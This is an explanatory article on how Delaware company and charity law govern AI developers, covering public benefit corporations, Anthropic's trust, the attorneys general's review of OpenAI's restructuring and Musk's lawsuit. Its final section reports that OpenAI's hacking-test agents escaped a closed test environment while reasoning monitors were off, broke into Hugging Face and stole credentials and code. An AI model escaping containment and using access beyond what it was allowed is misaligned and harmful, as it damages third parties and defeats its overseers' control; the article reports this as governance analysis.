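# Delaware and artificial intelligence: company law, the OpenAI review and the state's AI laws

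## Why Delaware law governs AI companies

Delaware, a US state of about one million people, is the legal home of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers. Both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco, but their founders registered them in Delaware, as the founders of large American companies usually do. Delaware law therefore determines what purposes their directors must serve, who may appoint those directors and who may sue them. The state used this authority most extensively in 2025, when its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed OpenAI's restructuring plan and allowed it to proceed only on conditions. Delaware's legislature has also passed AI measures that any state could pass, including a law on election deepfakes.

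Under the internal affairs rule, American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes among a company, its directors and its stockholders, wherever its offices and customers are. Other laws govern a company's dealings with outsiders. A Californian who blames a chatbot for an injury can sue under California law, and federal law covers the sale of shares to the public. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the federal securities regulator before going public, lists Delaware as the state of incorporation and a San Francisco address for the executive offices. A stockholder who believes that Anthropic's directors have breached their duties must therefore make the case under Delaware law.

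Founders may incorporate in any state, but most who expect outside investors choose Delaware, largely because of its Court of Chancery. Specialist judges there decide corporate disputes without juries and explain their decisions in written opinions. The resulting case law is so detailed that a lawyer can often tell a board in advance how the court would treat a decision. Delaware's corporation statute also lets a company put almost any rule for running the business in its certificate of incorporation (its founding document, also called its charter), as long as the rule does not contradict state law. This suits AI companies with unusual ideas about who should control them. Delaware in turn depends on its corporations, whose fees and taxes supply a good part of its budget and which can move their incorporation to another state, as Tesla did to Texas in 2024.

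### Company law and charity law

Delaware has two separate kinds of legal authority over an AI developer. One is company law, which is enforced mostly by stockholders. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty and care, and stockholders can sue them in the Court of Chancery for breaching it. They may sue over their own losses or, in a derivative suit, on behalf of the company. No state official routinely checks whether a board has done its duty. This works tolerably well in an ordinary company because directors must act for the stockholders' financial benefit, so stockholders have good reason to enforce the duty.

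A charity has no stockholders. Its directors owe their duty to a charitable purpose, and its beneficiaries are usually too many and too scattered to sue. The law therefore has the attorney general represent them. She can investigate a charity's directors, object when they propose to move its assets, and go to court to hold them to the purpose. This applies to OpenAI, Inc., the Delaware nonprofit at the top of OpenAI, whose purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

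This power extends only to the charity. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, described the limit in a letter to the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit incorporated, and California, where it holds its assets. The signatories included a former OpenAI employee and Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA. They accepted that both officials could protect the nonprofit's mission. But they wrote that if the board of a for-profit company put profit ahead of the company's stated purpose, only stockholders could act, and the attorneys general would have no direct authority over that choice, short of criminal activity.

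### The public benefit corporation

The critics had in mind a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company that Delaware created in 2013 in sections 361 to 368 of its General Corporation Law. Anthropic has been a PBC since 2021. OpenAI's business has been one since October 2025, with special charter terms that the attorneys general negotiated.

Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation must promote the company's long-term value to its stockholders. They may consider workers, customers or the public only to the extent that this benefits stockholders financially, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). A PBC's directors have broader duties under the current version of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*.

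The company first names one or more specific public benefits in its certificate. Almost any benefit qualifies, because the statute covers any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Its examples range from artistic to technological effects. No official approves the wording. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked up Anthropic's filings and quotes the 2021 version, in which the company promises to develop advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replace that phrase with humanity's long-term benefit. All of the versions describe the company's own business, done responsibly, and give no standard for judging whether it has kept its promise.

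Section 365(a) requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. It does not rank or weight them, so a board could favour the benefit in one decision and profit in the next and comply with the section both times.

Section 365(b) protects the directors who do the balancing. They owe no duty to the people the benefit is supposed to help, so a chatbot user, or a worker whose job the chatbot replaces, has no claim under this part of the law. Directors do owe a duty to the stockholders and the company, but the standard is very low. A director is treated as meeting it if the decision was informed and disinterested (the director had no personal stake in it) and was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

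The legislature lowered the risk to directors further in 2020. A Delaware company's charter may excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under the amended section 365(c), a failure to balance is not bad faith or disloyalty, as long as the director had no conflict of interest and the charter does not provide otherwise. Previously, a company had to adopt that protection in its charter. The section also now makes clear that owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict.

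The same amendments made the form easier to leave. The act that created PBCs gave stockholders who opposed a conversion appraisal rights, which let them have a court set a fair price for their shares and take the cash. Section 363 also used to require special majorities, including a two-thirds vote in cases covered by an appendix to a guide for lawyers hosted by the law schools' association, AALS (2021). Both protections are gone, and section 363 now contains only a ban on mergers between PBCs and nonprofits. A PBC can drop its public benefit in the same way as it makes most other charter amendments, with a proposal from the board and a majority of the voting stock, unless its certificate requires more.

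PBCs have light reporting duties. At least every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement of the objectives its board has set for the public benefit, the standards the board has chosen to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. Section 366 allows but does not require a company to commit, in its certificate or bylaws, to publishing the statement, reporting more often or having an outsider certify the results.

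### Who can sue

Section 367 limits who can sue to enforce the balancing duty of a PBC's directors. The plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2% or $2 million in stock. Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still headed the section "Derivative suits", but since 2020 it has covered suits of every type, so a stockholder cannot avoid the threshold by suing in a personal capacity. In an ordinary corporation, a stockholder with a single share can bring a derivative suit, according to the online textbook Open Casebook.

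The size of this obstacle depends on whether the company has listed its shares. In an unlisted PBC worth $500 billion, roughly OpenAI's valuation in the autumn of 2025, the plaintiffs need about $10 billion of stock. The statute counts shares rather than dollars, so this conversion is approximate where a company has several classes of stock. By June 2026, when CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gave OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion, the required stake had risen to about $17 billion. Small holders may pool their shares, but it would take a great many of them. Realistically, only the nonprofit and a few very large investors could use the right, and those investors have little reason to demand less attention to profit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025) put the nonprofit's initial stake at roughly $130 billion.

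If the same $500 billion company lists its shares, the threshold is the lower of 2%, which is still $10 billion, and $2 million. A $2 million stake, or 0.0004% of the company, is therefore enough. The dollar figure sets the threshold for any listed PBC worth more than $100 million.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026), which lowered the holding a plaintiff needs. Before that day, a plaintiff would have needed about $30 billion of stock at the same valuation. After the listing, about 24,100 shares were enough at the offering price of $83, or about 17,900 at the opening trade of $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). A small pension fund could own that much stock, as could many individuals. OpenAI's threshold would fall in the same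 way if it listed its shares.

### The first test in court

Getting into court is one thing and winning is another. In May 2025 the signatories of the Not For Private Gain letter called a PBC's obligation to its benefit "toothless in practice" and wrote that no reported case had ever enforced one. That still appears to be true, although there is now a ruling on the form. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, describe the decision of 29 July 2026 in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management* as the first to address the fiduciary duties of PBC directors. (They are partners at Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that also acts for Anthropic.)

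The case concerned MPower Financing, a student-loan company that ran short of cash in early 2025 and risked breaching the terms of its debt. Two existing lenders offered new financing that would raise their ownership from about 25% to nearly 85%. A committee of independent directors hired its own advisers, checked the market for alternatives and accepted the offer. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the market check had been inadequate.

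In a conventional company, the plaintiffs could have relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court decision. It requires directors who sell control to seek the best price reasonably available, and judges examine closely how they did so. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because pursuing price alone is incompatible with a statute that requires them to balance several interests. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that he left open whether courts might adapt this close scrutiny to ask if the balancing itself was reasonable. He could dismiss the claim under Section 365(b) without deciding that question, because the plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested and had challenged only the search for a better deal, not the treatment of the other interests.

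The plaintiffs in the first PBC case wanted more money and lost. *Drakes Landing* establishes that directors may accept less than the best price. It does not settle what would happen if a stockholder complained that a board had neglected the public benefit, but its reasoning suggests that such a claim would be hard to win. Cook read the "ordinary, sound judgment" test as a bar on waste, which in Delaware law means a deal so one-sided that no sensible person would make it. A board with no conflicts and good minutes should pass easily. Reed Smith's *Decision of first impression* already advises boards to keep a clear record of how the directors weighed all three interests.

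### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic supplemented the statute with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and vote a special class of stock, Class T. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees could elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. By the October 2026 filing, the trust "generally" had the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders control most other matters through a company they own. It holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on everything put to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors.

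The trust's majority on the board depends on a seat it doesn't fully control. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust fills three of the seven seats outright, and the stockholders, with the founders in the majority, fill another three. The trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. After reading the filing, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

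xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went the other way. The story sometimes told is that it gave up PBC status and moved to Nevada, and only half of that is right. xAI was a Nevada company from the start, as The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported at the time, and a benefit corporation under Nevada's law, not Delaware's. It ended that status in May 2024, according to state records cited in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, while Musk was in litigation with OpenAI. On The Decoder's account, Nevada required an outside assessment every year and a public report, both stricter than anything in Delaware's statute. The stricter duties lasted only as long as the company chose to keep the form.

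### The case for the form and against it

The argument for the PBC is that it frees directors to put purpose before profit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter in 2022. Even if its directors had thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, rejecting his offer would have breached their duty to stockholders, because he was offering far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a PBC could have weighed the effect on the forum as well as the price. An AI developer's board might use the same freedom to hold back a lucrative model that it considered unsafe. A conventional board can often do this too, by arguing that caution will be profitable in the long run, so PBC status matters when it plainly won't be. Investors may pay less for shares in a PBC as a result. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested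 that some would discount Anthropic's stock because of its PBC status.

The counterargument is that nothing makes directors use this freedom. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly, and she wondered whether competition from less restricted Chinese models would lead American companies to loosen their own guardrails. The Not For Private Gain signatories doubted that even a well-meaning controlling stockholder could fix the problem. They argued that directors elected by a charity have the same balancing duty as directors elected by investors, and that if the charity fired directors for choosing profit, their replacements might feel bound to make the same choice. *Drakes Landing* weakens this last point, since directors who lean towards the mission now have good reason to expect protection, but it does not protect the mission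 from directors who lean towards profit.

Who picks the directors therefore matters a great deal. At Anthropic, trustees and founders pick them, and no charity controls the company for an attorney general to supervise. At OpenAI, the nonprofit picks them, which gave Jennings a say in the restructuring that she would not have had at an ordinary company.

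## The review of OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–2025

### The structure under review

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019, because it needed more money than donors would give, it set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The cap for the earliest investors was 100 times their investment, and any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit also managed this company, so a board that owed its duty to the mission decided what the business built, sold and released. Under the company's operating agreement (the contract that sets the rules for a limited liability company), the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI advised investors to think of their investment as something like a donation. It reserved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, for the nonprofit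 to govern. Microsoft, its largest outside investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology, but not to AGI. Because a charity was making the business decisions, Delaware's attorney general could in principle challenge any of them.

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days. The newsletter Obsolete reported that investors balked at the structure after that. In 2024 OpenAI began planning to remove the nonprofit's control.

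### From the first plan to the final deal

Jennings opened her review with a letter to OpenAI on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan came out. OpenAI published its own version on 27 December, under which a PBC would run the business and the nonprofit would hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than it had once expected and that investors putting in that much wanted ordinary shares. The plan would have reduced the nonprofit to a minority stockholder, and Jennings would have lost nearly all her authority over the business.

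Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018, was already suing in federal court in California and had asked the judge to block the conversion. Jennings filed a brief in that case on 30 December. She told the court about her review and her authority over the charity but took no side on Musk's request, which the judge later denied.

Opposition grew in April 2025, when a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Two weeks later the Not For Private Gain campaign published an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring. Former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed it. The letter listed safeguards that the public stood to lose, including the directors' duty to put the mission first and the nonprofit's claim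 to AGI. It also listed OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI had made that promise in the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles.

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, and OpenAI acknowledged at the time that it had held talks with both offices. The reversal was only partial, since the same announcement removed the profit caps. A week later Not For Private Gain objected that nonprofit control would not make up for the weak duties of a PBC's directors. OpenAI defended the revised plan in a letter to Bonta on 15 May. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accuses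 the April coalition of "serious misconceptions" about the organisation's charitable focus and commitment to its founding principles.

Jennings's office reviewed the new plan over the following months, with outside counsel and the investment bank Moelis & Company as its financial adviser. She wanted the safety mission to come before the PBC's financial interests, the nonprofit to control the PBC, and the nonprofit to be treated fairly, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* describes the negotiations as acrimonious. In September, during the talks, both attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board about deaths linked to ChatGPT. Bonta's office and OpenAI signed their agreement on 27 October. Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection the next day, and the recapitalization closed immediately.

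### What Delaware required

The Statement records Jennings's decision not to oppose the deal, on conditions. The most basic is that only the nonprofit may appoint directors of OpenAI Group PBC. It may also remove them. It holds these powers through its Class N stock, which was created for the purpose. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI Group PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval, as holder of these shares, to change its stated mission, to sell the company or its material assets, to issue more Class N stock or, outside certain acquisitions, to create other shares that vote on directors. The nonprofit has these rights only while it holds the stock, and only its own board can decide to give the stock up.

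OpenAI Group PBC must have the same mission as the nonprofit. On safety and security issues, its directors must consider only that mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. This is the biggest departure from an ordinary PBC, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests. The requirement is in the company's certificate of incorporation and relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, which lets a certificate vary the board's usual authority.

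The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit. It reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models and can order safety measures, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Under the California terms, the nonprofit and the PBC must also sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety decisions.

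The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the PBC's. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, held the post when the deal closed. He may attend all PBC board and committee meetings as an observer and receives the information the PBC's directors regularly get. Within a year of the deal, the nonprofit had to have a second director who was not on the PBC's board.

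The nonprofit also gets access to the PBC's research, models, intellectual property and employees, free of charge according to the California text. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. OpenAI must tell Jennings in advance about significant changes in its governance.

### Delaware's terms and California's

Every condition on Jennings's published list also appears in the California memorandum. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the two states' documents paragraph by paragraph and finds the detailed monitoring terms in both. Delaware's deal looks looser than California's in Jennings's press release because the release mentions advance notice only in general terms.

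OpenAI must give the attorneys general of both states 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission or a reduction in the nonprofit's Class N rights. Members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet each office twice a year, and senior PBC executives must be available every quarter. The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, whereas a PBC must by default send a statement to its stockholders only every two years. Both offices can hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, to study a transaction that requires notice. Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, and people who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties.

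Only the California memorandum commits OpenAI to keeping the head offices of both the nonprofit and the PBC in California, and it makes this subject to the mission and to the directors' duties under Delaware law. The board could presumably move them for a good mission-related reason after giving Bonta 21 days' notice. California also has the clearer route to enforcement on paper, because both parties to the memorandum accepted the San Francisco Superior Court for disputes and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Jennings can rely on her general authority over a Delaware charity, which she would ordinarily exercise in the Court of Chancery.

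Neither state has a veto over later changes. The 21 days give an attorney general time to study a proposal and, if necessary, ask a court to stop it on the ground that the nonprofit's directors are breaching their duty.

### A risky release under three sets of rules

Suppose OpenAI has a model that would earn $10 billion in its first year. Testers find that it would give moderately skilled criminals real help in attacking hospital networks, but the risk is just below the level at which the company's safety rules forbid release.

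Under the old operating agreement, the nonprofit's directors made this decision and had to ask whether releasing the model would serve the mission. Investors' lost returns were not a reason to release it. If the directors released it just for the money, Jennings could sue them for breaching their duty to the charity. They could respond that the revenue would pay for research and so advance the mission.

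In an ordinary PBC, the board would weigh the $10 billion against the hospitals' interests and the stated public benefit. A court would almost certainly uphold either choice if the directors were informed and disinterested. Jennings would have no say, and most stockholders with enough shares to sue would profit from the release.

OpenAI Group PBC's directors must disregard the stockholders' $10 billion, because a model that helps people attack hospitals plainly raises a safety and security issue. The Safety and Security Committee can stop the release even though the model passed the company's own threshold. If the committee's members allow the release to protect revenue, they breach their duty to the charity, and the attorneys general can act. In this example, the new rules work much like the old ones, and directors can still argue that revenue serves the mission.

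If the model were instead secure but would put a great many people out of work, the PBC's board might treat that as a business question, and the ordinary balancing duty would then apply. Not For Private Gain criticized the mission-only rule for not expressly covering other decisions in which profit and mission conflict, such as lobbying. But the rule does cover everything the committee's members do in that role, so the committee could bring some borderline cases under it by taking them up. How far the committee can go depends partly on a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that OpenAI had not published when the deal closed.

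### The nonprofit's stake and warrant

The recapitalization also changed what the nonprofit owned. It had reportedly held only about 2% of the old company's equity, but it was also entitled to profits above the investors' caps. An early investor who put in $100 million with a cap of 100 times, for example, could collect up to $10 billion, and any further return on that money went to the nonprofit. This claim was worth little if OpenAI did moderately well, but the nonprofit stood to receive most of the gains if AGI made OpenAI the most profitable company in history.

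In exchange, the nonprofit received ordinary stock, a 26% stake worth about $130 billion at the time. That was more than the roughly $30 billion reportedly under discussion in January 2025. Later share issues reduced the stake to about 22.5%, but its value still grew because the company's valuation rose. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy put the nonprofit's assets at roughly $200 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

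The nonprofit also holds a warrant, a right to receive additional shares if OpenAI Group PBC's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. From a starting valuation of $500 billion, the company would have to be worth at least $5 trillion. The warrant makes up for some of the lost claim on extreme profits, but outsiders could not calculate how much because OpenAI had not disclosed the number of shares or the full terms of the old caps. Moelis advised Jennings on the price, while Bonta's agreement relies on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit.

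Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant would tempt the nonprofit to favour speed over caution, because it assumed that the share price had to rise tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI's wording refers to the price after 15 years, which makes the pressure to hurry weaker. The nonprofit's stake in the company creates a larger conflict. The nonprofit has promised $25 billion for health research and technical work on AI resilience, and most of its wealth is in shares of the company whose releases its committee may have to stop. OpenAI regards the stake as an advantage. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

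### The critics' case

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain compared the outcome with OpenAI's old structure and its first restructuring plan. The table lists its main findings on control.

| | Old structure, 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | That of a minority stockholder | Appoints directors; can halt releases |
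| Attorneys general's reach | All of the nonprofit's management | Almost none over the business | The nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed terms |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |

The campaign called the result a "substantial improvement" on the first plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission. Its main doubt was about the people involved, because every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board when the deal closed. The nonprofit's power to dismiss the PBC's directors means little if the people who hold it would have to dismiss themselves, and training in fiduciary duties is a modest remedy. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That overlooks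 Altman's dismissal in 2023, although his quick return gives little reason to think the nonprofit could enforce such a decision.

Stockholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The campaign feared that they would use this power against directors who took the mission too seriously. That would be difficult in practice. If the nonprofit voted its 26% against removal, the other stockholders would need about 90% of the remaining votes, which they could not reach without Microsoft's roughly 27%. The nonprofit would also choose the replacements. This protection weakens as the company issues new shares and dilutes the nonprofit's stake. At 22.5%, the other stockholders would need about 86% of the remaining votes.

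The objection that the nonprofit lost control over AGI is harder to answer. Under the old terms, OpenAI could have built AGI and decided not to sell it, since Microsoft had no rights to it. The October 2025 deal extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 and included models developed after AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods last until 2030 or until an expert panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first, according to Fortune (2025). The nonprofit can still block an unsafe system, but it has no general right to decide what AGI is for or who profits from it.

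A lawyer in Jennings's office called the OpenAI Charter, with its promise to stop competing and assist, one of the "key concessions". The California text requires the PBC to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use. But the concession may be weaker than the lawyer's description suggests, because the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain concluded that it does not legally bind the PBC.

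Jennings defended the outcome, saying it lets OpenAI keep innovating while strengthening the guardrails on its technology. Under the old structure, she could question every business decision through the nonprofit, though she made little visible use of this before the review. She no longer has that power, but she now has specific written commitments to enforce and regular meetings at which to ask about them.

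### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had donated about $38 million to OpenAI, argued that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed the charity he helped found. A win might have undone the deal the attorneys general had approved. But the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had already dismissed his claims on the nonprofit's behalf, because a former donor and director has no standing to bring them. That left his own claims, chiefly for fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust.

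In January 2026 Musk asked for the nonprofit to pay him more than $100 billion. On 7 April, three weeks before the trial, he asked instead for the money to go to the nonprofit, for Altman and Brockman to lose their posts, and for the court to unwind the recapitalization. OpenAI (2026) objected in a court filing that Musk had not tried to stop the deal in the autumn of 2025, and that his own expert on nonprofits had testified that his concern was with earlier restructurings. It also argued that Musk's proposals would displace the two attorneys general, who had spent over a year on their review and still supervised the nonprofit.

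On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims as untimely, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the Daily Journal that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues that the case shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to hold a nonprofit to its purpose. That work therefore falls largely to Jennings and Bonta.

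Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge had suggested that an appeal would face difficulties, and no ruling on one had been reported by early December 2026. The recapitalization remains in force.

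## Delaware's supervision of OpenAI's safety since 2025

### The child-safety letter

Jennings pressed OpenAI about the safety of its products before she finished reviewing its restructuring. In the first week of September 2025, she and Bonta met the company's lawyers in Wilmington. On 5 September they wrote to OpenAI's board about the dangers of ChatGPT, especially to children and teenagers. They cited the suicide of a young Californian after long conversations with the chatbot, and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. They wrote that "whatever safeguards were in place did not work", according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*.

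Adam Raine, a Californian, was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August, alleging that ChatGPT had given him explicit instructions. Delaware Black's *DE Attorney General Joins Scrutiny of OpenAI* reported that Jennings and Bonta asked the board for details of OpenAI's safety practices and governance and called for "immediate remedial action".

The attorneys general based their legal argument on OpenAI's own purpose, which was unusual for a complaint about a consumer product. Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?* summarises their reasoning that the restructuring was subject to their review and that OpenAI had to make sure it did no harm before it could talk of benefiting humanity. In a passage quoted in MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025), they wrote that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that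 their offices would enforce it.

If the two officials are right, the nonprofit's directors breach their duty to the charity when they tolerate a dangerous product, even if no statute forbids its design. A director who replied that the mission concerns artificial general intelligence would have a weak argument, because the Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission as including the safe development and distribution of the technology. A director could also argue that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users helps far more people than it hurts, and courts usually leave that kind of judgment to directors. In September 2025 the two officials did not need a court to agree with them, because OpenAI wanted their consent to its restructuring.

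A much larger group of attorneys general had written to 12 AI companies, including OpenAI, on 25 August. WHYY counted 44 of them, while *California AG to AI Industry* (Werner 2025) counts Bonta and 44 others. The attorneys general objected to sexually suggestive and manipulative conversations between chatbots and children, and singled out Meta, whose chatbots had reportedly engaged in romantic role-play with minors. They wrote that some of this conduct appeared to break their states' criminal laws, which apply to any company, whatever its purpose.

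OpenAI responded to the pressure with parental controls and began work on software to estimate a user's age. It also agreed that teenagers and adults should have different standards of privacy and freedom. According to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025), Bonta said he was encouraged but pointed out that OpenAI had a reason beyond user safety to make changes while he and Jennings were reviewing its plans.

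The October 2025 deal requires OpenAI to continue to mitigate risks to teenagers and others, although Jennings left this term off the list she published. In a report on OpenAI's first ten months under the agreements, Not For Private Gain (2026) rated the company "partially compliant" with the term. OpenAI had taken steps to protect minors, but Florida's attorney general was suing it over whether they were adequate, and outside experts had raised similar concerns. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general asked OpenAI and other companies for stronger safeguards, according to Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). By August 2026 OpenAI was supporting legislation on the issue, including a California bill on children's use of companion chatbots, which it backed in a letter to the state's governor (OpenAI, 2026).

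The term gives Jennings an ongoing reason to ask what OpenAI is doing for young users. It would be hard to enforce through a lawsuit, because a company that keeps introducing safeguards can say it is mitigating the risk even if they work poorly.

### The conditions in their first year

Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI, assessed 20 commitments in the two states' documents. It found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed it compliant with another eight because there was no public sign of a breach. It rated three as potentially breached, one (the teenage safety term) as partly met, and one as uncertain. The other two had not yet fallen due. The campaign gives reasons for each rating and credits OpenAI where it finds evidence of compliance.

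The best evidence that the conditions have some effect comes from Musk's trial. Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. At other times, its requests for more information had held up a release. He said that nobody had pushed back. His testimony suggests that the committee does not simply approve whatever the company wants to sell. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved or how long the delays lasted, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee stopped something dangerous or only asked for a little more testing.

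The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. By September the nonprofit had hired people to give away money but had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, and the PBC does do the research. Jennings had insisted on keeping the committee in the nonprofit so that someone outside the business could overrule it on safety. But part-time directors with no staff have to depend on the business for most of what they know.

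Two commitments had deadlines. One required the nonprofit to have, by 28 October 2026, a second director in addition to Kolter who did not sit on the PBC's board. In September Kolter was still the only one. OpenAI had appointed two new directors in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but they joined both boards. Each runs a company that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to feature it on its website. The condition is easy to meet, since any director who sits on both boards could leave the PBC's.

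The other deadline, which Not For Private Gain also expected around the end of October, was for the PBC's first annual report on its progress towards the mission. The campaign wanted the report to include the contract that defines the committee's approval rights and an explanation of what the company counts as a "safety and security" issue. Without a definition, neither the public nor a stockholder can tell whether the mission-only rule applied to a given decision.

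Jennings may know more than the campaign does, because the agreements entitle her office to regular meetings with OpenAI's directors and executives. Neither her office nor OpenAI has disclosed how often they meet or what they discuss.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the authorities.

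The incident tests the committee's role because the agents did their damage during development, before OpenAI had offered the most capable of the models to anyone. Most discussion of the committee concerns its power to halt a release, which could not have prevented this damage. However, the committee can also require safety measures while a model is in development.

According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity to the hacking tests on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop them. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company repaired it and resumed testing three days later. The monitors that OpenAI normally uses to check a model's written reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation, but it has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.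 Either the members knew in June and have to explain why they let the tests continue, or they were supervising the company without the information they most needed.

Not For Private Gain cites the break-in and says the rule that directors must consider only the mission on safety issues was "potentially" breached. That goes further than the evidence. The rule binds directors, and employees may have made all of these decisions without consulting a director. A bad decision also does not prove that anyone made it for money. To show a breach, Jennings would need records of directors weighing revenue or a launch date against the risk.

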